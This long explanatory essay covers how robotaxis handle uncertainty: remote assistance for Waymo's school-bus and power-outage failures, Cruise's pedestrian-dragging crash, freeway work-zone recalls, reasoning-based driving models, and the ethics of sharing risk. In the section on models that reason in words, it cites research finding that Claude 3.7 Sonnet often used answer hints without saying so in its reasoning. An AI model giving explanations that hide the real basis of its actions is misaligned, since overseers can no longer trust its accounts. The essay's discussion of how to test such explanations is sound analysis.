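In the example, the chance of active signals is 90%, and the car should wait whatever the helper answers, so asking has no value even if the reply is immediate. With these costs and this helper, asking can change what the car does, and so be worth some delay, only when that chance is between about 0.002% and 1.9%. The car should wait without asking above that range and go without asking below it.

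Questions with lower stakes are worth asking much more often. Suppose a van has stopped ahead, and it may be parked or waiting in a queue. Overtaking a queue carries a penalty of 3, and waiting behind a parked van carries a penalty of 1. Helpers mistake a queue for a parked van 5% of the time and a parked van for a queue 2% of the time. Their answer can change the decision whenever the chance of a queue is between about 0.7% and 87%. At 50%, the expected penalty is 0.5 if the car waits and 0.085 if it follows the helper's answer, so asking is worthwhile as long as the delay adds a penalty of less than about 0.4.

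The car also has to be somewhere it can safely wait. Signal delay makes remote assistance unsuitable for avoiding imminent collisions, and Waymo does not use it for that. By Waymo's published figures, a signal takes about 150 milliseconds each way between a car and a US centre. At 17 mph, the speed of the Santa Monica car, a car travels 2.3 metres during the round trip, not counting the time a person needs to look at the picture.

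The car had plenty of time at the school bus. It had no passenger, and the law also required the traffic behind it to wait. It would have caused very little inconvenience to make the car stay stopped until its own sensors clearly showed that the bus's lights were off and its arms were folded.

### School buses before and after the recall

The Austin case was one of a series. On 22 September 2025 in Atlanta, a Waymo car came out of a side street at right angles to a stopped school bus. It stopped, then drove around the front of the bus, close to pupils who were getting off, and along the other side past the stop arm. The regulator, NHTSA, opened an investigation the next month. In *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), it judged that similar incidents had probably happened before, given that the fleet was driving about two million miles a week.

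Waymo's engineers found a cause in October, which the company described in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with NHTSA. The software had long included features to keep cars from holding up priority vehicles, including school buses. In August 2025 Waymo released a version that predicted other road users' intentions differently. As a result, a car that had stopped for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was in the way of the bus or another priority vehicle, and moved off to clear the road.

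Getting out of a bus's way is usually courteous, and the new predictions may well have been better on average. The fault came from combining them, so checking the older feature alone would not have revealed it. A later Waymo recall, over freeway work zones, also involved wrong priorities, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026).

Waymo installed a fix in all 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November 2025 and filed the recall on 10 December. It knew of 12 traffic citations linked to the fault, and no collisions. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reported that the company believed its cars now performed better than human drivers around school buses. The five drivers on East Oltorf Street suggest that human drivers may set a fairly low standard.

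Austin's school district told NHTSA of five more incidents in November, after Waymo said it had made the changes. Some may have involved cars still waiting for the update. The district asked Waymo to stop operating around schools at pick-up and drop-off times, and Waymo refused. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman asks what would make a company suspend operations when it has proof that its software commits offences that would get a human driver a ticket. He adds that Waymo could have put safety drivers in the cars. Either measure would have given the company time to check the correction on real school runs without relying on it.

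Besides the 12 January incident, the NTSB lists one on 14 January involving a bus on a special-needs route. It then began investigating a case from 25 March, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* (2026). In all, Austin's schools documented 19 violations and Atlanta's six, The Straits Times reports. In one Austin case, a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a pupil was crossing.

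On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether a recall has worked. Most of the incidents it had identified happened after 17 November 2025, the day Waymo finished installing the correction. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026.

Both statements can be true, and neither settles whether the correction worked. NHTSA gives a count of incidents, not a rate. The faulty version was in wide use for only about two months, the period since is much longer, and Waymo's weekly mileage had roughly doubled by February 2026. If there had been 10 incidents in the two months before the correction and 15 in the four months after it, at twice the weekly mileage, the rate per mile would have fallen by more than 60%. Waymo's reply is also inconclusive, because an illegal pass leads to a citation only if a camera or an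 officer records it and somebody follows it up, and because schools close for much of the summer.

The correction also addressed only one kind of error, by changing how the software ranks getting out of the way against staying put. As far as the published facts show, the car on East Oltorf Street moved because an agent told it that the signals were off, and no change to that ranking would prevent such a mistake.

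### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, three weeks before the wrong answer in Austin, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights across the city went dark. Waymo's cars could not get answers from remote assistance quickly enough.

The rule at a dark traffic light is to treat the junction as a four-way stop, where everyone stops and then takes turns. Waymo's software follows this rule, but its cars would sometimes also ask an agent to confirm that it was safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company introduced these checks out of caution, early in its deployment, and that they had worked in smaller outages. In this outage, the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals, but they sent so many requests at once that a backlog formed, and cars stood in the road waiting for replies.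 Waymo eventually suspended its service in the area.

KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that more than 1,500 cars stalled for at least two minutes. City officials quoted in ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* cited nearly 1,600 stoppages. These figures seem more likely to count stoppages than cars, because 1,500 cars would have been about half of Waymo's national fleet. Waymo's own crews and tow trucks had to retrieve about 60 of the stalled cars.

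One of the stalled cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes, and others blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation, according to the San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA, 2026). KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that city dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times and that one of them spent 53 minutes on hold.

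Such a service can jam quickly, as some invented figures show. Suppose that 70 agents can each handle three requests a minute, or 210 in total. On a normal day, 3,000 cars each ask for help once every half-hour. That makes 100 requests a minute, so the agents are idle more than half the time.

Suppose the traffic lights go out in a city with 800 of the cars, and each car reaches a dark junction after every minute of driving and asks for confirmation. The other 2,200 cars still need about 73 answers a minute, which leaves 137 for the 800. Each of the 800 then gets an answer about every 5.8 minutes and spends nearly five of those minutes standing still. The company would need about 225 agents to keep up. If the cars asked at only one dark junction in five, the wait would drop to about 50 seconds, and at one in ten there would be hardly any queue.

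On ordinary days the company can manage with few agents because its cars run into problems at different times. If each of 3,000 cars has a 1% chance of needing an agent at a given moment, independently of the others, about 30 will need one, and the number will very rarely exceed 50. During a power cut, the cars' problems are no longer independent. Hundreds of cars are in doubt at once for the same reason, and there are too few agents to help them all.

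Each question also makes every other car wait longer, so a habit of asking that is sensible for one car can be harmful across a fleet. In the example of the stopped van, asking was the better choice as long as the penalty for delay was below about 0.4. The penalty may be below that limit for a ten-second wait but above it for a five-minute one, and a car that ignores the length of the queue will ask in both cases.

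Engineers often treat stopping as the natural fallback. It was the safe choice at the school bus, but it is a poor one in the middle of a dark junction, where a stationary car can block an ambulance. The cars in San Francisco also blocked one another. Stanford CIS points out that clearing such a jam may mean moving particular cars first, which is difficult if remote assistance handles each car separately.

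A failure that affects many cars can also cut their connection to the people who help them. The San Francisco power outage knocked out mobile networks, and Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) warned that an earthquake, flood or fire could leave hundreds of robotaxis stuck at once. Waymo told Markey that a car that loses contact can keep driving until it finds a suitable place to pull over. The company blamed its problems in San Francisco on the volume of requests, not lost connections.

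Waymo has since given its cars information about regional outages so that they cross dark junctions more decisively. It also told the city that it had improved its staffing for major incidents, trained its hotline staff further and set up a system for prioritizing problems. The outage information should help in the next power cut, but it won't help when something nobody has planned for, such as smoke over half a city, affects many cars at once.

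Other remedies don't depend on guessing the cause. Zoox, another robotaxi company, told Markey that it monitors its helpers' workload and makes fewer cars available when it is high. A company could also apply one helper's answer about a junction to every car that reaches it in the next few minutes. That would make the queue much shorter, but if the answer were wrong, all of those cars would act on it.

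### What companies disclose about their helpers

All seven companies refused to tell Markey how often their cars need help. Waymo disclosed that about 70 agents are on duty worldwide at any time, roughly half of them in the Philippines, for a fleet of 3,000. It withheld the ratio of agents to vehicles as confidential, although those two figures give about one agent for every 43 cars. The figures don't show how many agents can answer a given kind of question, or how long the queue gets when many cars need help at once. At a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo's representatives also declined to tell San Francisco's supervisors when the company would have more capacity.

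Markey's office emphasizes transmission delays, which average 100 to 300 milliseconds one way at the companies that gave figures. Such delays matter a great deal for remote driving, which Tesla allows at up to 10 mph, but much less for a stationary car that will wait several seconds for an answer. The office also objects that Waymo's helpers in the Philippines need only a local driving licence. That may be a fair concern, but the agent who gave the wrong answer in Austin was in Michigan.

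It would be more useful to know how often helpers are wrong. Waymo has at least some of the data, since it measures whether its agents' answers are correct. It takes agents off live work after a mistake until they have retrained, and requires all of them to requalify every six months. In 2025 the certification company TÜV SÜD audited the programme and confirmed that it followed the industry's best practice. None of this shows whether the error rate for school buses is one in 20 or one in 20,000, and the right decision in the example above depends on that rate.

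No federal standards cover remote assistance, according to the office of Senator Edward J. Markey. A 2024 California law, AB 1777, gave companies until 1 July 2026 to provide a phone line on which first responders can reach a person within 30 seconds. This requirement addresses waits like the dispatcher's 53 minutes on hold, but it does not limit how long a car may wait in a junction for an agent.

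Regulators could ask for the agents' error rates without much expense. Waymo already trains its agents on recordings of real events, and it could mix recordings of school buses with known answers into their ordinary work. To show with 95% confidence that they wrongly say "No" less than once in 9,200 times, the agents would have to review about 27,600 recordings of active signals without a mistake. At 20 seconds each, that is a little over two hours' work for each of 70 agents.

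## Choosing between dangers: the Cruise crash and the freeway work zones

Remote assistance can help only if the car waits for an answer. If the car can't carry on as planned and doesn't wait, it has to choose a fallback manoeuvre by itself. It usually stops where it is or pulls over, and either can be the more dangerous choice.

### The pullover in San Francisco

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi in the next lane. The robotaxi belonged to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The engineering firm Exponent reconstructed what followed in a technical review, which Cruise published with some passages blacked out. The robotaxi braked too late and ran over her at about 19 mph. It stopped, but its software had classed the collision as a side impact, so it then pulled over, dragging her underneath it for about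 20 feet (6 metres) at up to nearly 8 mph. She survived with severe injuries.

The pullover was a safety feature. Philip Koopman explains in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024) that the car was trying to reach a minimal risk condition, a stopped state in which a further crash is as unlikely as the car can make it. Pulling over would have been reasonable if another vehicle had hit the robotaxi's side, because the kerb is a better place to stop than a traffic lane, but no such collision had happened.

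Suppose we give staying in the lane an invented penalty of 1, for the obstruction and the risk from traffic behind. Pulling over has a penalty of 0.1 if nobody is under the car and 1,000 if somebody is. Pulling over then has the lower expected penalty only if the chance that somebody is under the car is below about one in 1,100.

Suppose also that the software was tracking a pedestrian just ahead when she disappeared and the car jolted, and that this makes it 20% likely that she is under the car. The collision detector reports a side impact in 10% of cases where a pedestrian is under the car and in 99% of other collisions. After that report, the chance that she is there is still about 2.5%, which is 27 times the highest chance at which the car should pull over. The car should therefore stay where it is, even though the report is probably right.

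Cruise's software did not keep using its earlier evidence in this way. According to Koopman's *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024), it lost track of the woman after the first car hit her. When it began to pull over, it no longer took into account that the robotaxi had just run over what was presumably a pedestrian. Her legs were partly in view of one camera, but the software did not detect that the car was dragging her. Exponent concluded that an attentive human driver would have known the car had hit something and would not have driven on without finding out what.

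Koopman suggests that after hitting a pedestrian, a car should wait for a person's confirmation before it moves. That would probably have worked here, since Cruise's remote assistance staff seem to have known about the dragging almost immediately. But the rule applies only if the car detects that it has hit a pedestrian. A safer version would require confirmation after any collision, unless the car can rule out that somebody is underneath.

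He also argues that the robotaxi had several ways to avoid hitting her in the first place, because she was already in danger in the next lane before the other car hit her. As in Santa Monica, the answer depends on how early a careful driver would have slowed down.

Waymo later found a similar fault in its own cars. In May 2026, a police officer signalled one of them to stop at a junction, and it did, according to the Vietnamese newspaper Tiền Phong's *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*. Crossing traffic then hid the officer. When the junction looked clear, the car set off without permission and hit a vehicle that came out from behind the obstruction. The software had recognised the command but did not reliably keep following it once the officer was out of sight.

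The car would have kept waiting if its belief had carried over from one moment to the next. If officers change their signal at random moments, every 40 seconds on average, a command to stop has an 88% chance of still being in force five seconds after it goes out of view. Waymo finished updating the software on 6 November, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

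### Why a car can't simply stop on a freeway

After the crash, Cruise recalled its cars and changed the software so they would stay still after a collision like this one. Staying still is usually right on a city street, but a stationary car on a freeway is a serious danger to itself and to everyone behind it.

At 65 mph, a driver who takes 1.5 seconds to respond and brakes at 7 m/s² needs about 104 metres to stop. If a lorry hides the stationary car until it is 50 metres away, that driver will hit it at about 61 mph unless there is room to swerve. In the earlier example, if the penalty for staying in the lane rises from 1 to 50, the car should pull over whenever the chance that somebody is underneath is below about 5%, rather than below one in 1,100. That chance is still 2.5%, so the car should now pull over.

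A planner for fast roads therefore needs a high penalty for stopping, but the penalty can be too high. In May 2026 Waymo recalled cars because, on faster roads, they might slow down but not stop when they detected a flooded lane they might not be able to cross (NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026*, 2026). Too high a penalty for stopping in fast traffic would produce this behaviour.

### Cones on the freeway

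Waymo's cars started taking passengers on freeways in November 2025. Waymo told NHTSA about one event in Phoenix on 11 April 2026 and five on 19 April in which its cars did not recognise ramp closure signs and drove past them into planned work zones. The company restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars received information about closures and responded to them.

On 18 May, seven Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes closed for active construction. Elliot Slade, who was probably a passenger in one of them, said in CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* that there were construction signs, lights and police in the distance, and that the car "sped up". It eventually left the freeway for a residential neighbourhood. Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day, and in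 June it recalled 3,871 cars.

In the recall filing, Waymo says the software wrongly ranked avoiding other freeway hazards above staying out of the work zone "and/or" failed to recognise the zone. Waymo doesn't name the other hazards in the filing, or say how many of the seven cars had each fault.

Waymo's first recall filing, on 17 June, only outlined the remedy, but the amended version of 2 July gives more detail. The new software is better at recognising work zones, gives them more weight against other hazards and slows the car when it may be in one. It also improves the car's response to emergency vehicles there, which suggests that Slade's account of the police had some basis. Outside the software, Waymo made changes to identify planned closures in advance and to let remote helpers do more for a car that has entered one.

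Waymo began installing the software on 16 June and finished by 29 June. It told NHTSA that freeway operations began to resume on 25 June, but passengers seem to have waited longer. On 29 July, Holt (2026) reported the return in *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*. A day later, Barmann (2026) expected Bay Area freeway rides within days in *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall*. These dates could all be right if Waymo first resumed without passengers or in only a few places.

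### Two ways to rank dangers

The "and/or" in Waymo's explanation matters because the two faults need different corrections. Suppose a car at 65 mph comes upon cones across its lane. It can brake hard and wait for a space in the next lane, or drive on between the cones. Braking has a 1 in 200 chance of causing a rear-end collision, which carries a penalty of 1,000, so its expected penalty is 5. Driving into a closed lane should carry a penalty of 200, for the danger to workers and passengers. If the cones are strays, driving on carries no penalty.

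With those penalties, the car should drive on only if the chance of a real closure is below 2.5%. The table shows what happens if the software recognises the closure poorly, gives it too small a penalty, or both.

| Chance the software gives to a real closure | Penalty for entering one | Expected cost of driving on | Expected cost of braking | What the car does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5 | 0.05 | 5 | Drives on |
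| 90% | 5 | 4.5 | 5 | Drives on |
| 1% | 200 | 2 | 5 | Drives on |
| 90% | 200 | 180 | 5 | Brakes |

The first three cars behave the same way, so nobody could tell from a video which fault each has. Correcting only one fault in the first car would leave it driving between the cones. Waymo was therefore right to work on both recognition and ranking.

This planner gives each danger a weight, so enough of one danger can outweigh another. A planner could instead use a fixed order of priority. It would first keep only the actions that do best on the top item, then use the second item to choose among those, and so on.

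If the planner ranks avoiding other traffic above staying out of closed lanes, the car always drives between the cones. Driving on involves no risk from the traffic behind, so the second priority never affects the choice, even if it is certain that people are working in the lane. If the order is reversed, the car brakes hard on a busy freeway for the slightest chance of a closure, such as a single cone that has fallen off a truck.

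Designers can soften a fixed order of rules by applying a rule only above some level of confidence, say 50%, but the car then completely ignores a 40% chance of a work zone. A fixed order has the advantage that an inspector can read it and object to it, which is much harder with hundreds of weights or a learned planner.

Many planners combine a few firm limits with weighted penalties for everything else. Waymo has not published enough to show which method was at fault. Its school-bus recall also involved a wrong ranking.

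Slowing down when the car may be in a work zone is the most robust part of the remedy, because the car doesn't have to be certain that it is in one. Slowing also has little downside once the car has entered a closed lane, because cones keep out most of the traffic behind, which is the usual reason not to slow on a freeway. With a response time of 0.25 seconds and braking of 7 m/s², a car needs about 68 metres to stop from 65 mph, but only 8 from 20 mph.

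### From the June fix to the November ban

The remedy did not end the problem. On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars drove into a work zone on US 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, another Waymo tried to pass California Highway Patrol vehicles that were running a traffic break, in which police hold back all the traffic on a freeway. The Waymo briefly drove onto the shoulder before the police blocked its way, according to Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*.

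California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo stopped offering freeway rides in all its markets the same day, though it continued testing with people behind the wheel (Kelety (2026), in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*).

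On 19 November Waymo filed another recall over closed freeway lanes, this time covering 4,488 cars. The filing showed that there had been more incidents than the DMV had mentioned.

| Dates in 2026 | What the cars did | What Waymo changed afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | Drove past ramp closure signs into planned work zones, in six events | Restricted freeway driving, then improved awareness of closures and the response to them |
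| 18 May | Drove between cones into closed lanes (seven cars) | Restricted freeway driving, then installed new software in June |
| 1 October to 6 November | Entered closed lanes, in eight incidents | Narrowed the system's operating conditions on 6 November |
| 9 November | Entered coned-off lanes (three cars) | Added restrictions on 10 and 11 November, then recalled the fleet |

The change on 6 November was meant to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes", according to the filing quoted in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026). Three days later, more cars drove through cones. A restriction like this depends on predicting where closures will be, and it doesn't help a car that meets one anyway.

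At the end of November Waymo was still working on a final remedy. For now, it is keeping its driverless cars off freeways. This prevents them from entering closed freeway lanes but doesn't teach them to recognise closed lanes.

Waymo says that none of the 11 incidents in October and November caused a collision or an injury. This is weak evidence about the danger, because even if one such incident in ten led to a collision, there would be a 31% chance of seeing none in 11. Waymo also hasn't published how many closures its cars handled correctly over the same period, so outsiders can't work out whether the June software reduced the rate of these incidents.

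### Why the next closure may be different

Each time, Waymo responded reasonably to the events it had just examined. But the April cars missed signs at a ramp, the May cars drove between cones, and the car on 6 November encountered moving police vehicles. A human driver would take any of these to mean that the road was closed or about to close. Software that has learned what a particular sign or row of cones looks like may not recognize that they all mean the same thing.

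Correcting mistakes case by case can be slow. Suppose ten common kinds of closure cause half of a fleet's mistakes, and 990 rare kinds cause the other half in equal shares. If each correction works for only one kind, correcting the ten common kinds halves the number of mistakes, but halving it again takes another 495 corrections. Real corrections usually cover some similar cases too, so progress would be faster than this, but a good result on replays of past incidents is still weak evidence of how the fleet will handle the rare kinds.

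A correction can also create new problems. If Waymo makes its software quicker to recognise work zones, its cars will brake for more stray cones and harmless roadside barriers. On a freeway, those false alarms could cause the rear-end collisions that the old ranking was perhaps meant to prevent.

To get its cars back on California's freeways, Waymo has to show the DMV that they can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other roadway situations. The last category is open-ended, but for construction zones, Waymo could show with 95% confidence that its cars enter fewer than one closure in 1,000 if they handled about 3,000 without a mistake. Those closures would have to be as varied as the ones the cars will meet later, and could not be ones the engineers had used to develop the fix. Test drivers can collect these cases safely, but it will take time.

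### Models that reason in words

Some developers hope to handle unfamiliar scenes with models trained on text as well as images. Because that text includes a great deal about roadworks, police and accidents, such a model may be able to work out what a traffic break is for without having encountered one on the road. In the San Francisco crash, it might have inferred that the pedestrian could be under the car, because she had been in front of it before it hit something.

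Nvidia, which supplies chips and software to carmakers, described one of these models in *Alpamayo-R1* (2025). The model takes in camera images and the car's recent movement, then writes a short explanation of what the car should do and why, such as slowing down because cones close the lane ahead. A second component generates the car's path. Nvidia trained the model on recorded drives with explanations that link each decision to something in the scene. It then used reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward, to improve the explanations and make the paths more consistent with them.

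In Nvidia's tests on difficult scenes, the model planned paths up to 12% more accurately than a version trained to produce paths without explanations. In road tests it responded in 99 milliseconds, which is fast enough for most driving. A car at 65 mph travels 2.9 metres in that time. But Nvidia measured accuracy by how close the model's path came to the one a human took, which is not ideal for work zones, because a path half a metre from the human's may be on the wrong side of a cone.

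Waymo's own model of this kind only supplies hints to the faster software. On 18 May, the model may have detected the cones and the planner may have given its hint too little weight, or the model may have missed them too. Neither the fleet's incidents nor Waymo's filings show which happened.

Independent tests have been less encouraging than Nvidia's. In *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?*, Xie, Kong, Dong and colleagues (2025) asked 12 vision-language models questions about driving scenes, including with degraded images and, in some tests, no images at all. The models often still gave plausible answers, based on general knowledge or the wording of the question instead of the scene. These were mostly general-purpose models, so the result may not apply fully to one trained for driving. Even so, a model that describes a typical freeway when its cameras can't see the real one is least reliable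 in the situations people want it for.

The explanations would be more useful if they were the real reasons for what the car does. If the model generates an explanation that the lane is closed but then plans a path into it, the explanation hasn't made the car any safer. Nvidia measured whether the path matched the explanation, and found that reinforcement learning raised the agreement by 37%. Since agreement can't exceed 100%, it must have been below about 73% before that training.

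Even perfect agreement would not prove that the explanation caused the action, because a model can choose a path first and then produce a suitable reason. Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* by adding hints about the answers to text questions. When Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, it mentioned the hint in its reasoning only about a quarter of the time. Driving models may do better, particularly if engineers train them for consistency, but the engineers need to check whether they do.

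Engineers can test a model's explanation by editing a recording. If the explanation is that the car is slowing down because of the cones, removing the cones from the images should change both the explanation and the speed. If the car still slows down, something else was responsible. Engineers can also change the explanation, from "the lane is closed" to "the lane is open", and see whether the path changes.

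Until such tests give good results, it is safest to let these models make the car more cautious but not less. A warning about a possible work zone could lower the car's speed or prompt a call to a helper, while a statement that the lane looks open would not override the other software. A wrong explanation would then cause a false alarm, not send the car between the cones. False alarms would still have to be rare, because each one could leave the car moving slowly in 65 mph traffic.

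## Sharing out risk: the Moral Machine and Germany's rules

In the freeway example, the penalty of 200 for entering a closed lane covered harm to workers and passengers together. Expected cost adds up harm regardless of who suffers it. But two manoeuvres can be about equally dangerous overall and endanger different people. Somebody then has to decide how the car should share out the risk before anyone can call either one "best".

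### Forty million choices

One way to decide is to ask the public. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) describes a website where visitors choose what a driverless car should do when it can't save everyone. In one scenario, the brakes have failed. If the car stays on course, it kills two elderly men and an elderly woman who are crossing against the signal. If it swerves, it kills the man, woman and boy inside it. The site opened in June 2016 and collected 39.61 million decisions from more than 2.3 million people in 233 countries and territories.

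Each session had 13 scenarios, most of which the software drew from about 26 million possibilities. The scenarios varied in species, number, age, sex, fitness and social status, and in whether the people were passengers or pedestrians, whether the pedestrians were crossing legally, and whether the car had to swerve to spare them. Because the software mixed these nine features at random, Awad and colleagues could estimate the effect of each one separately, averaged over the others.

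The strongest preferences were for sparing humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. Users were 49 percentage points more likely to spare young characters than old ones, so they chose the young about three times in four. They only weakly preferred sparing pedestrians over passengers, or staying on course.

Awad and colleagues also sorted 130 countries into three clusters, grouping those that gave similar answers. The preference for sparing the young was much weaker in a cluster that includes Japan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, and stronger in one made up largely of Latin American countries. Users from poorer countries with weaker institutions were more tolerant of pedestrians who crossed illegally. In countries with more economic inequality, users favoured people of high status more strongly. A carmaker that followed these results would have to program its cars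 to make different choices in some countries than in others.

Forty million answers make the random error tiny, but they can't correct for who chose to visit the site. Awad and colleagues acknowledge that their sample may not match the population of any country, and they advise policymakers not to treat the results as final. Even a perfect sample would show only what people prefer, which may not be what a car should do. For example, users tended to spare executives over homeless people, and few would want a car to act on that preference.

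### Small risks, many times over

The main objection to the Moral Machine is that real cars don't face such choices. A car can rarely predict with certainty that somebody will die, or who it will be. In Tempe, Uber's software kept switching its classification of Elaine Herzberg between vehicle and bicycle, so it could not have estimated her age. Awad and colleagues accept that their scenarios are technologically unrealistic, because the car identifies every character and predicts every death with certainty.

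They reply that a car still has to divide up the risk when harm is only possible. It does so through ordinary choices, such as how fast to go, when to brake and how much room to leave. Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022), in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, likewise replace the question of who should live with the question of who bears how much risk. The objection is a good reason to ignore the Moral Machine's exact percentages, but it doesn't remove the problem of how to distribute risk.

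An invented example shows why. A driverless car catches up with a cyclist on a two-way road. It can pass close to the cyclist or move out towards the oncoming traffic. One unit of risk is a 1 in 100 million chance of a serious injury.

| | Passing close | Moving out |
|---|---|---|
| Cyclist's risk | 4 | 1 |
| Passenger's risk | 1 | 2 |
| Oncoming driver's risk | 0 | 3 |
| Total risk | 5 | 6 |
| Highest risk to one person | 4 | 3 |

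Nobody would notice the difference on a single trip. But if a fleet made 100 million such passes a year, passing close would seriously injure about four cyclists and one passenger, while moving out would seriously injure about one cyclist, two passengers and three oncoming drivers.

The car should pass close if "best" means the fewest injuries, but move out if it means keeping the risk low for whoever is worst off. Even if engineers measured all six risks again and confirmed every figure, people could still disagree about the manoeuvre, because they never disagreed about the figures.

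More data can help only by changing the figures. If the cyclist's risk from a close pass were 6, moving out would have both the lower total and the lower maximum. If it were 2, passing close would have both. Between 3 and 5, the two principles conflict, and sensor data can't determine which one to follow.

The car could also stay behind the cyclist until the oncoming lane is clear. That will often be safer for everyone, but on a busy road the wait may be long, and drivers behind may start to overtake both the car and the cyclist. Somebody has to decide how much delay to accept for a given reduction in risk, just as somebody has to set the weights in any planner.

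### Germany's rules

Germany has tried to settle part of this in advance with 20 rules, published in 2017 by its Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving. A former constitutional judge chaired the commission, whose 14 members included lawyers, philosophers, engineers, a bishop and executives from Daimler and Volkswagen. The rules start from the view that driverless cars should cause less harm than human drivers and should avoid dilemmas by driving defensively.

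If harm is unavoidable, Rule 7 requires the car to accept damage to animals or property when this can prevent injury to a person. Rule 9 prohibits "any distinction based on personal features", such as age or sex, in unavoidable accidents. Awad and colleagues point out that Rule 7 matches the public preference for humans over animals, while Rule 9 clashes with the strong preference for the young. They expect a strong backlash the first time a car sacrifices children, though they don't claim that public preferences must prevail.

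The government took up both principles in its 2021 law on autonomous driving. The bill (Bundesregierung, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und des Pflichtversicherungsgesetzes*, 2021) requires an accident-avoidance system that gives the highest priority to protecting human life. Where the car can't avoid endangering one life or another, the system must apply "no further weighting on the basis of personal characteristics" (translated from the German). The government explains in its memorandum that it preferred a general rule that sets limits for programmers because a list of particular dilemmas would always have gaps.

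Under these rules, a car may not choose the homeless person over the executive, and it must hit a parked car rather than a pedestrian. But the rules don't settle which way to pass the cyclist, because both ways put people at risk and the choice doesn't depend on anyone's personal characteristics. The commission's Rule 5 requires as little risk as possible to vulnerable road users, which favours moving out, but the bill's accident-avoidance clause has no such wording.

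The rules are also unclear about whether the number of victims should matter. The commission would not let a car sacrifice one person to save several others. It drew on a 2006 judgment in which Germany's Constitutional Court held that the state may not use innocent people as a mere means of saving others. Yet Rule 9 permits "general programming to reduce the number of personal injuries". The commission reconciled the two by distinguishing a known victim from a risk that everybody shares. It compared such programming to compulsory vaccination, which harms a few people whom nobody can identify beforehand but lowers the risk for all.

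That argument works only if the programming lowers everyone's risk equally, as the commission specified. If people take turns being the cyclist, the passenger and the oncoming driver, passing close gives each of them an average risk of about 1.7 per encounter, compared with 2 for moving out, so everyone should prefer passing close. But someone who cycles every day and never takes a robotaxi faces a risk of 4 when the car passes close, instead of 1 when it moves out, and so doesn't benefit from the lower total. The commission did not agree on what a car should do when several people are already in imminent danger and it can save only some of them, and recommended further study.

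Putting life before property is also harder when the danger is only a probability. Taken literally, the rule would require a car to wreck a parked van to avoid a one-in-a-billion chance of injuring somebody. Any fixed order of priorities has this weakness, including the ones for freeway hazards. The commission recognised that damage to property can also injure people, for example if a road tanker leaks. It kept the simple rule because engineers could build it and because it expected the rule to prevent harm in most cases.

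The ban on using age needs interpretation as well. A car that slows down outside a school because children run into the road is using age to predict behaviour, not to decide whose life matters more, and forbidding that would be absurd. Frailty is a harder case. An old person may suffer a worse injury than a young one from the same impact, so a planner that ignores age will underestimate the old person's risk. Accounting for frailty would give old people more protection, but it would also distinguish between people by their physical constitution, which Rule 9 prohibits.

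### A planner that keeps count of each person's risk

Geisslinger and colleagues, who had been arguing since 2021 for a move from the trolley problem to the ethics of risk, turned principles like these into a working planner. It generates many possible paths for the next few seconds and estimates the risk that each path creates for every road user nearby:

risk = probability of a collision × harm if it happens

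The probability comes from a neural network that forecasts a most likely path for each of the other road users, with a spread around it. Harm is a number between 0 and 1, calculated by a model that Geisslinger and colleagues fitted to American crash data on serious injuries. It depends mainly on how abruptly the crash changes a person's speed. If a 1,500 kg car runs into a cyclist while travelling 10 m/s faster, and the cyclist and bicycle together weigh 90 kg, the cyclist's speed changes by about 9.4 m/s and the car's by about 0.6 m/s. The model has separate settings for people inside vehicles and for pedestrians and cyclists. It leaves out age, sex and damage to property.

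The planner then rejects any path that exceeds a maximum acceptable risk, provided that another path is available. If none is, it ignores comfort and travel time and takes the path that scores lowest on risk.

For each remaining path, the planner adds up weighted penalties for discomfort, travel time and risk. The risk penalty combines several principles. One is to keep the average risk per person low, which ranks the paths by total risk. Another is equality, measured by the average difference in risk between pairs of people. A third is protecting the worst-off, measured by the greatest harm anyone could suffer, however unlikely.

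To apply them to the cyclist, suppose a close pass has 8 chances in 100 million of hitting the cyclist, with a harm of 0.5, while moving out has 4 chances in 100 million of a head-on collision, with a harm of 0.75 for the oncoming driver. These figures give the same risks of 4 and 3 as before.

| Principle | Passing close | Moving out | Favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average risk | 1.67 | 2 | Passing close |
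| Average difference between two people | 2.67 | 1.33 | Moving out |
| Greatest possible harm | 0.5 | 0.75 | Passing close |
| Ceiling of 3.5 on anyone's risk | Exceeded | Met | Moving out |

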